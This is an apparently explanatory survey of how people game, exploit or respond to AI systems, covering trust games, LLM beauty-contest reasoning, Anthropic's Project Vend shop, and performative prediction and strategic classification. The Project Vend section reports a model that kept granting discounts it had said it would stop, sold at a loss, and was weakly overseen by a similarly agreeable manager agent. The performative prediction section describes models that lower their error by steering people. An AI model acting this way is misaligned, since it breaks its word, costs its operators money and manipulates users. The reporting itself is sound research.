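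Practice could also explain the lower guesses against the models, since every student played against humans first. In three of the four sessions, the human version came fourth or fifth in a series of similar contests, so students had already had time to think the game through. In those sessions, the gap between the average guesses shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.153). The share of students guessing zero still triples, from 5.6% to 16.7%, though this increase is only borderline significant. The experiment is better evidence that a minority switched to equilibrium play than that people in general guess lower against a machine.

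The students who expected perfect reasoning were wrong about these two models. ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude (version 2) both guessed 50, the average guess of a level 0 player. But the mistake did not make the students lose. When both opponents guess 50, a guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any other guess below 50 also wins. A student could therefore win while badly mistaken about the models, and see no reason to change her mind. A fraud filter might benefit from the same kind of overestimate until customers find out how it behaves.

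### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People who expect a machine to cooperate do not always cooperate with it. For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine online experiments with almost 2,000 people. Each person played one game once, for money, and knew whether the partner was a human or an AI. The AI was a simple program that cooperated as often as people in the same position had. In the first four experiments, all participants learned about the AI was that its developers wanted it to reason much as humans do.

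The clearest result comes from the Trust game, in which the first player can stop at once, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. In the other three games, the players choose at the same time. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players get nothing if both defect. In the Stag Hunt, a player gets 100 points for cooperating with a cooperative partner and only 50 for defecting.

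| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations is statistically significant, so people did not cooperate less with the AI because they distrusted it. They cooperated less where they could profit from its cooperation. The Stag Hunt is also evidence against the idea that people mainly wanted to beat a machine. In that game, defecting against a cooperative partner would have put them ahead of it but earned them 50 fewer points than cooperating, and they did not cooperate significantly less with AI than with humans. The evidence for a gap is weaker in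 the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken than in the Trust game, because those two gaps pass the 5% threshold only with the one-sided tests Karpus and colleagues used, which check for a difference in one direction.

The second player in the Trust game doesn't need to reason any steps ahead, because she has already seen her partner cooperate. Taking the 100 points earns her the most money whether the partner is a person or a program. Three quarters of people turned the extra money down when it would have come from a person, but only a third did when it would have come from an AI. The two groups faced the same payoffs but differed in how much they cared about the partner. A model with exactly the right number of reasoning steps would fail to predict this difference if its designers had learned people's preferences from records of people dealing with each other.

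A first player who trusts the second earns 70 points if the second player cooperates and 0 otherwise, while one who doesn't trust gets a safe 30. Trusting therefore earns more on average only if at least 43% of second players cooperate. It earns about 53 points at the human rate of 75%, but about 24 at the 34% rate that the AI met. A machine that had learned from human records to trust its partners would therefore do worse than one that never trusted anybody.

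Karpus and colleagues also designed a game to isolate exploitation of a kind act. The first player decides whether to begin, and the second player then decides whether to stop or continue. Continuing is the kind act, because it risks a loss and cannot earn the second player more than stopping would. If she continues, the first player chooses between $1 for each of them and $2 for herself alone. Most first players began the game (86% with a human partner and 91% with an AI), which made sense only if they expected their partner to continue. When the partner did continue, 43% of first players split the money equally with a human and 22% with an AI. Those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI.

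In further experiments, half the participants learned that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. They still exploited it in the Trust game, which is a concern for a company whose assistant handles refunds. In Chicken, the effect was weaker than in the earlier experiments. Karpus and colleagues think this is partly because people were generally more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic, when these sessions took place. They also note that an institution differs from a particular person who would bear the loss, a case they did not test.

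### Country, repetition and disclosure

This treatment of machines varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the Americans from the 2021 paper. As second players in the Trust game, 56% of the Japanese participants cooperated with an AI, against 34% of the Americans. The Japanese participants cooperated somewhat more with humans (66%), but the difference was not significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of them cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. At the Japanese rate in the Trust game, a machine that trusted second players would earn about 39 points on average, so it would do better by trusting people in Japan but not in the United States.

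People who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt in Japan than in the United States, with averages of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Culture is a plausible reason, but the samples also come from different times, and the Japanese sessions were held in the summer of 2021, during the pandemic. But a general rise in cooperation would not explain the result well, because the Japanese participants cooperated with humans slightly less than the Americans had. Both samples predate ChatGPT, and people's feelings about machines may have changed now that many talk to one every day.

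Most deployed systems interact with the same person many times, but there is less evidence about repeated interactions. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, compared single and repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory. In the single games, people were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a human. In the repeated games, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent, and more of them defected while expecting their partner to cooperate. This happened even though the agent was playing on behalf of a human.

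The result for single games conflicts with the American result from 2021, which was borderline. The result for repeated games matters more to a designer. Repetition normally gives people a reason to cooperate, because a cheated partner can retaliate in the next round. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues used games of a fixed length, so players knew when retaliation would no longer be possible.

People started out more cooperative with a current-generation chatbot than in the Spanish study. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed end against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Some chatted with it before every round and others only before the first round of each game. Cooperation was high and, at first, similar to that in an earlier experiment in which 108 people played each other. The study used a different model from the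 Spanish one, had open-ended games and let people talk to the model, so comparing the two does not show which of these differences made people more cooperative.

Hiding that a partner is a machine can make people more cooperative. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithms learned to get people to cooperate, but only as long as people thought they were playing a human. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports a more recent study of people whose partners could let an AI decide for them. People showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was deciding, and behaved normally when they were unsure. But Karpus and colleagues warn that if people can never tell whether they are dealing with a machine, they may start to treat other humans as they treat machines. They also warn against advertising AI as unconditionally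 benevolent, because people who believe this can more easily decide to exploit it.

### How far ahead language models reason

A model that deals with people needs to estimate how they will respond, and researchers have mostly studied these estimates through the model's own play in games. An early study, *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (2024), found that the strategic reasoning of the models of the time was between level 0 and level 1, lower than that of human players. Like people, the models moved towards the equilibrium when they played repeatedly.

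*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a different way of prompting could raise GPT-4's measured depth of reasoning. The program first asks GPT-4 what each opponent would do if that opponent did not think about the others. It then gives GPT-4 these predictions and asks for a response to them, and it can repeat the cycle any number of times. With three levels, the measured depth rose from 0.25 to 1.89, close to the 1.91 that Zhang, Mao and colleagues calculated for readers of financial newspapers. In a ten-round contest with a target of 0.8 times the average, a player using two levels won 65% of rounds on average, compared with 16% for a player that answered directly. However, all the opponents were also copies of GPT-4, so the win rate is weak evidence of how well the method predicts people.

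Later models can take several steps without such help. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, collected 100 sets of answers per game from each of six models. Three were "reasoning" models, trained by their developers to work through a problem step by step before answering. The table shows estimates of τ, the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. The last column covers the two-person guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. Blanks mark models that failed the test of whether they could calculate a best response.

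| Player | Beauty contest, target 2/3 | Beauty contest, target 4/3 | Two-person guessing games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0 | |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0 | 1.51 |
| People | 0 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The 0 for people in the first column looks strange because it comes from the same Nagel experiment in which many guesses matched one or two steps. The confidence interval for people runs up to 1.09, and the interval for Claude 4 Sonnet runs from 0 to 4.23, so small differences in this table mean little.

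The drop between the first two columns is too large to dismiss in this way. With a target of four thirds, the reasoning is the same but leads up to 100 instead of down to 0, and five of the six models played as if at random. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had seen many descriptions of the usual game in training and few of this one. If so, some of the apparent depth of reasoning in the first column comes from memory of a famous puzzle. Feedback helped. When groups of copies of one model played ten rounds and saw the results, every model except Gemini 1.5 ended up close to the equilibrium with either target.

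People still did better in the 11–20 money request game, which has no single equilibrium number to remember. Kader and Lee estimate that Arad and Rubinstein's students took just over three steps of reasoning on average. Only the Gemini reasoning model matched them, and the other five models showed little reasoning beyond the first step. So the ranking of people and models changes between games, much as individual people's levels of reasoning do. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

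### How rational models think people are

A model may guess low in the beauty contest because it predicts that its opponents will reason strategically, or merely because it repeats the textbook answer. Changing the description of the opponents can separate these explanations. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) did this with five models and 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments, collecting 50 answers per model for each version.

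All five models' guesses varied with the description of their opponents, so the guesses did not reflect one fixed depth of reasoning for everyone. When the target was half the average guess, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 5 on average against people who do well on a test of cognitive reflection and 21 against people who do badly on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.1 and 17 against the same two groups.

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models behave in a more sophisticated way than the human participants, because the models' guesses were mostly lower. Their university's news item, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, goes further and says the models often play "too smart" and lose because they assume people are more logical than they are. Guessing below the human average is not enough to show this, because the winning number is also below the average. Against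 Nagel's students, GPT-4o's average guess of 22 was close to the winning number of about 24.5.

A fairer test compares people's actual average guess with the average each model expected, assuming the model's guess was its best response. If the target is two thirds of the average, a guess of 22 implies an expected average of 33. The table gives this implied average for the four larger groups whose exact averages are known, ignoring the small effect of the model's own guess. If the implied average is below the actual one, the model overestimated how far people reason.

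| Opponents and target | Actual average | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, 2/3 | 37 | 33 | 33 | 24 | 22 | 4 |
| Nagel's students, 1/2 | 27 | 41 | 39 | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29 | 39 | 36 | 31 | 35 | 24 |
| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 19 | 31 | 32 | 23 | 11 | 1 |

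The models overestimated people in 11 of the 20 cases and underestimated them in the other nine. Llama overestimated them every time, often by a wide margin, and its explanation reached the equilibrium in 61% of its answers across all 16 versions. GPT-4o and its smaller version overestimated people only in the first row. Four of the five models underestimated the first-year students' reasoning.

People are not very good at predicting each other's guesses either. Nagel's students were asked to guess two thirds of the average, and their average guess would have been right if the average had been 55, which is 18 points higher than it was. Four of the five models came closer to the true average. Alekseenko and colleagues write in their introduction that models "tend to see competitors as more sophisticated agents than human players do". The table is compatible with that claim, but not with the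 stronger claim that models generally overestimate how rational people are.

The prompt is another reason for caution. It mentioned no prize, and it told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model could take this as an instruction to imitate a student instead of trying to beat one. Wording also changed some models' guesses. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's students rose from 22 to 34. When they presented the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, Llama chose 0 every time in ten of the 16 versions.

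The models could adjust to a description of people, but none explained why 0 can never lose against a single opponent, which is a simple fact about the game. To learn how much strategic reasoning an assistant attributes to its users, a developer would therefore have to test it in the setting where it will work, with several wordings, and compare its predictions with what those users do.

### A shop run by Claude

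Anthropic's Project Vend shows what can happen when a model deals with real customers who want something from it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, almost all of them Anthropic employees, through the office's messaging service.

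Anthropic's first report, from June 2025, describes how employees persuaded the model to give them many discount codes, then used the codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. The model also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered employees 25% off, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, partly because the model had also sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

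The customers needed no more than one step of reasoning, since they saw that asking worked and so they asked. It is not clear that the model misjudged them, because it could discuss the flaw in the employee discount sensibly once someone raised it. It may have understood what customers wanted and given it to them anyway. In that case, estimating people's depth of reasoning more accurately would not have saved the shop.

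In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models took over the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave them a system for tracking customers, better tools for researching products, and a record of what each item in stock had cost. It also added a second AI agent as a manager, which was supposed to keep the shopkeeper to its financial targets. The shop expanded to other cities, and weeks in which it lost money became rare.

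After the manager arrived, the shopkeeper gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credit went up. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of the manager. The two agents ran on similar models with the same inclination to please, so the manager was a weak check on the shopkeeper. Anthropic gave more credit to a procedure that made the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

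Project Vend was not a controlled experiment, because the models, tools and procedures changed together. The customers were also AI company employees, many of whom enjoyed finding out what they could get away with. Ordinary customers might push less hard, or harder if more money were involved. But a shopkeeper that has to check an item's cost before naming a price is harder to talk into selling at a loss, whoever the customer is.

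## Predictions that change the behaviour they predict

After Anthropic tightened the rules for its shopkeeper, customers who had learned how to get discounts had to learn the new rules. Developers of fraud filters, lending models and route planners go through the same cycle whenever they retrain a model on people's responses to the last one. This cycle is an example of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language. A performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an action instead of describing something.

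The mathematics of performative prediction shows when repeated retraining settles on one model. It also shows that a model may have the lowest loss partly because it makes people easier to predict.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts could not work, because people would act on them and change the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954.

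Suppose a city publishes a forecast of the share of drivers who will use a bridge. If it forecasts 0%, drivers expect an empty road and 80% of them use the bridge. If it forecasts 100%, only 20% do. If the share falls at a constant rate in between, a forecast of 50% comes true, because 50% of drivers use the bridge after reading it. Simon argued that when the outcome is plotted against the forecast, any unbroken curve from one side of the graph to the other must cross the line where the two are equal.

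The argument fails if people's behaviour changes abruptly at some threshold. If everybody avoids the bridge when the forecast is 50% or more and uses it otherwise, every forecast the city could publish is wrong.

### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a research paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. They write θ for a model's parameters, such as the weights a lender puts on income and debt. D(θ), the distribution map, gives the distribution of people's features and outcomes after the lender deploys that model. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a person Z, the performative risk is the average loss after people have responded:

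PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice, because the model both makes the forecasts and affects the people it forecasts. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, is the best one for the data it causes:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them, even when another model would have a lower loss once people responded to it.

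D(θ) covers every kind of response, including a patient lying, a driver changing route and a pupil getting extra help after a poor forecast. So the theory applies whether or not people reason strategically. But as in the pharmacy example, a developer cannot work out D(θ) from old records.

The original framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. In Sagheb and colleagues' experiment, however, drivers treated the same car differently after meeting it many times. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the framework, in which the next round of data depends on people's current behaviour as well as on the model.

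### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, adapted here to a school exam. Let X be +1 for pupils with a good record and −1 for pupils with a poor one. A pupil passes with probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, and the school's model forecasts this probability as 1/2 + θX. Here μ is the effect of the record itself, and ε measures how strongly pupils respond to the forecast, which may encourage or discourage them.

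Suppose μ = ε = 0.2. Before the school has a model, 70% of pupils with good records pass. The school trains a model on this data, which gives θ = 0.2, and tells these pupils that they have a 70% chance of passing. This encourages them, and 74% pass. The school retrains and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% pass. With further retraining, the forecasts approach that of the stable model, which has θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25 and correctly forecasts that 75% will pass.

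To find the optimal model, split the squared loss into two parts:

loss = [1/4 − (μ + εθ)²] + [(μ + εθ) − θ]²

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecaster knows the true probability, and it shrinks as the pass rates move away from 50%. The second part is the penalty for forecasting the wrong probability. Together they simplify to 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 in this example.

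| Model | θ | Forecast for a good record | Actual pass rate | Remaining uncertainty | Penalty for wrong forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

Under the optimal model, pupils with good records are told they have an 83% chance when the true figure is 77%, and pupils with poor records are told 17% when the true figure is 23%. These exaggerated predictions widen the gap between the two groups' results, which makes each pupil's result easier to predict, so the optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model.

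### Accuracy gained by changing people

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning fits the model to people as they are now, and steering changes their behaviour so that the model makes fewer errors. In the school example, the optimal model's whole advantage over the stable model comes from steering. If pupils kept behaving as they do under the stable model, the optimal model's forecasts would have a loss of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. The change in pupils' behaviour lowers that loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

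The effect on pupils is small here because the response is weak. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.35, 35% of pupils with poor records pass under the stable model, and only 28% pass under the optimal model. The optimal model still scores better on the loss function, which measures only how well the school predicts results, not whether pupils pass.

This steering matters for safety because it can happen without anyone intending it. If developers test several models on live users and keep the one with the fewest errors, they may select a model that makes users more predictable. Training on stored records carries less of this risk because all the candidate models use the same data. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) also finds that minimising performative risk can have larger side effects than using methods that ignore the shift in the data.

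A stable model can also do harm. Suppose a hospital stops offering an operation to patients its model predicts will die. If the operation would have saved some of them, their deaths make the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when a medical model can cause harm and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. It also shows that a model that gets worse at separating them may be doing good. For example, doctors may give extra care to the patients with the worst forecasts, and those forecasts turn out wrong because the patients recover.

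Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect the data, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. A developer who monitors only accuracy could keep the harmful hospital model and withdraw a helpful one.

### When retraining settles

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The first is the sensitivity of the data, ε. Changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement as the average distance the data points would have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one.

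The other two quantities describe the loss function. Its strong convexity, γ, is its minimum curvature, so a larger γ guarantees that the loss rises more steeply as the parameters move away from their best values. Its smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the parameters or a data point.

If the deployed model changes by one unit, the next retrained model changes by at most εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, this number is less than 1, so each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable one. After *k* rounds,

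distance to the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × the starting distance

Ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the starting distance if εβ/γ is 0.5, but may leave about a third if it is 0.9. In the school example, each round leaves a fifth of the previous distance, which is why the forecasts settled so quickly.

When ε is at least γ/β, retraining may still settle, but it is no longer guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases where it never does. They also show that retraining can fail to settle if the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth, even when people respond only weakly.

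Retraining fails for the bridge whose drivers all switch at 50%. If the city keeps fitting its forecast to the latest data, it publishes 0%, then 100%, then 0% again, and is completely wrong each time, with a squared loss of 1. A constant forecast of 50% would have a loss of only 0.25, but retraining never produces that forecast.

The invented pharmacy could get into the same loop. Suppose it approves reports of lost medicine automatically whenever most of the previous month's reports were true. Automatic approval encourages false reports, the share of true ones falls from 90% to 30%, and the pharmacy starts asking for proof. The false reports then stop, the share returns to 90%, and the pharmacy drops its checks again, so each month's rule fits the previous month's reports rather than the current ones.

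If people respond only weakly to a model, a stable model is also close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

How often to redeploy a model also depends on how strongly people respond to it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, deploying after every small update works well when people respond weakly, while collecting more data between deployments reaches a stable model faster when they respond strongly.

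The theorem gives no guarantee for a language model that its developer keeps retraining on users' behaviour, because the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters. In *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to many clients, such as hospitals, that train a shared model without pooling their data. Their proof still needs strong convexity and a limit on sensitivity, but the limit applies to weighted averages across the clients, so one hospital whose patients respond strongly need not prevent the model from settling. They also report good results in simulations with neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

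The theorem also does not give a value for ε, so the developer has to measure it. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they generated the applicants' responses from a formula. A bank would need to know how its own applicants respond.

### Ignoring, chasing or anticipating the response

These ways of training a model correspond to different depths of reasoning about people. A developer who trains once chooses the best response to how people behaved before the model was deployed, and ignores how they will react to it. One who retrains chooses the best response to how people behaved last time, and so adjusts to their reactions only after they happen. Like Nagel's students, who adjusted their guesses to the previous round's average, the developer can approach an equilibrium without thinking further ahead. If people also choose their best response to the model,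 a stable model is part of a Nash equilibrium.

A developer who minimises performative risk anticipates how people will respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision, this is the same as acting as a Stackelberg leader. Anticipating the response is difficult because the developer has to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that deploy variations of a model and observe what happens. These methods experiment on the people the model is used to assess, some of whom will be assessed with a worse model.

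### Who leads when both sides adapt

The theory so far lets people respond to each model before the developer changes it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can study it and write whatever gets through. But if the developer retrains it every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers do better to anticipate how the filter will react. Zrnic and colleagues prove that when one side adapts much faster than the other, play moves towards the equilibrium in which the slower side leads.

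According to one account, groups of ride-sharing drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on. The drivers could act first and plan around the algorithm's response because it reacted quickly.

Following can be better for the developer too. In one model, applicants can raise a feature, such as a credit score, without changing the outcome the lender wants to predict. Suppose the feature's true weight is 1 and applicants can raise it by up to 2 units. If the lender leads, it sets the weight at 0.2, the applicants raise the feature by 2, and each gains 0.4 points. If the applicants lead, they raise the feature by only 1, because raising it further would make the lender give it less weight. The lender then sets the weight at 0.5, and each applicant gains 0.5 points. The lender's avoidable loss is 0.25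 when it follows, compared with 0.4 when it leads.

This outcome depends on all applicants holding back. An applicant who raised the feature by 2 while everyone else stopped at 1 would gain a full point and hardly affect the weight. Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as a single learner, which fits drivers who coordinate with each other better than it fits loan applicants who have never met. The result also depends on the regression having no constant term, since a constant could absorb a shift that all applicants share.

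*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested how the speed at which an AI adapts affects individual people. Participants moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible. The circle's size was their cost, and it depended on the mouse's position and on hidden actions by an AI that was reducing a cost of its own. Thirty people played each version of the game in 25-second trials. The AI had five speeds, from not adapting at all to immediately choosing its best response to the participant's action.

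In the main version, the mouse position was −0.25 on both axes at the Nash equilibrium and +0.25 at the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader. People's median position was close to the Nash equilibrium when the AI was slow, around 0 at a middle speed, and close to the Stackelberg equilibrium when the AI was fast. People's costs fell as the AI sped up, but the AI's cost was lowest at the middle speed.

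The participants could become leaders without reasoning about the AI. Their instructions mentioned only the circle, but when the AI replied at once, they saw its reply as part of what happened whenever they moved the mouse. Another 30 people saw a map of the costs at nearby positions, calculated as if the AI would stay where it was. They ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, probably because the map left out the AI's reply.

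A developer who speeds up retraining may therefore give users the leader's position, which could help both honest patients and fraudsters. The experiment used short trials and a simple game, so it cannot show how much this matters for a filter that people encounter over months.

### People who know that an AI has predicted them

Being predicted can also affect people who cannot influence the prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. Participants knew that their choice could not change the contents. Taking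 both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second study, of 601 people, the share was 45% with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Chatting with an AI beforehand made no significant difference (42%).

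The third study put 303 people in imagined situations, such as deciding whether to decline a job interview after another firm had predicted whether they would look elsewhere. About 27% made the equivalent choice when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction, so the effect is not unique to AI.

People might take only Box B because they treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Even then, taking only Box B pays more on average only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. In the second study, people who faced an AI estimated its accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, and the estimates did not differ significantly between those who took only Box B and those who took both boxes. Many of those who took only Box B therefore gave up the extra dollar without enough confidence in the AI to justify that choice.

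The experimenters had programmed the predictions, so no AI had made them. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each one. The AI always "predicted" that half of the people would take only Box B and that the other half would take both boxes. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although its predictions never changed.

The rise came from the group whose predicted choice was both boxes. Box B was always empty for this group, and fewer of them chose it alone over time. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people learned from repeatedly finding the box empty, but anyone judging the AI by its success rate would still have thought it was improving. In the last round, 30.6% of this group still took only Box B, twice the share in the second study's random condition.

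If everyone had chosen the option that paid most given the prediction, nobody would have taken only Box B. A large minority did, giving up money to match what they thought the predictor had predicted. A designer who assumes that people will exploit a predictor once they know about it would be wrong about this group.

### Measurements outside the laboratory

Field measurements of performative effects are much rarer than theorems about them. The most precise comes from web search. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of people's ordinary searches. Over five months they collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. In searches where Google normally shows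 advertisements or shopping boxes, combining these elements with lower placement cut clicks by 66% on average.

The people searching had no need to think about Google's ranking system, so these effects do not depend on strategic behaviour. They still mislead a developer who retrains on clicks, since a page may get many clicks mainly because the previous model put it first. Randomly rearranging the results allowed Mendler-Dünner and colleagues to separate the effect of position from what people wanted.

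*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a newer field experiment, in which caseworkers at public employment agencies received predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed. The predictions were meant to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their beliefs and behaviour, but not in the way intended. When staff use a model's predictions in their work with the public, the developer has to predict how both the staff and the public will respond.

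Rodemann and colleagues also use job seekers as an example, with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. In their example, a high-risk prediction makes a person more likely to get a place on a training programme, and the training helps people find work. They use the records to illustrate limits on how wrong a model can be when it moves from a test group to the whole population. These limits become looser as the predictions move more people into training, so an agency can be less sure how accurate its model will be beyond the test group.

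In the worst case Rodemann and colleagues describe, the people in a pilot test behave as the model predicts and retraining reinforces the match, but the wider population does the opposite. For example, a routing app might look accurate among a few test users in San Francisco, then send drivers across the Bay Area onto the same road because it predicted that road would be quiet. The researchers suggest using the share of pilot users who change their route because of the predictions to estimate how the whole population will respond. The company could measure that share by withholding the predictions from a random group of pilot users and comparing the routes the two groups take.

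## Screening rules when only some people game them

A lender or university that publishes its criteria has a harder problem than the routing company, because the applicants who respond to them are trying to look qualified. Much of the theory of strategic classification, in which people can spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision, assumes that everyone who could gain by doing this does it. When only some people do, a rule made stricter to counter gaming turns away honest applicants who qualify, and it may make as many mistakes as a rule that ignores gaming.

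### A published rule and the cost of meeting it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this fact to select pupils, parents would soon buy large numbers of books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call tactics like this "gaming" because they give an unintended advantage without breaking any rule. The mathematics applies equally to lies, such as the false reports in the pharmacy example.

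The model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, which accepts or rejects each applicant. The Contestant sees it and may then change her features, at a cost that both players know. The Jury wants its decision to be correct for her original features, while she wants to be accepted at the lowest cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and rejection −1, so she changes her features only if that gets her accepted and costs less than 2.

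The Jury is a Stackelberg leader, and its best rule usually asks for more than it would need to if nobody could respond.

How hard it is to find the best rule depends on the costs. Sometimes each position has a fixed price, however the applicant reached it, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For costs like these, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best possible accuracy as the Jury wants. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no fast method can always find even a local optimum, which is a rule that is better than similar rules but not necessarily the best overall.

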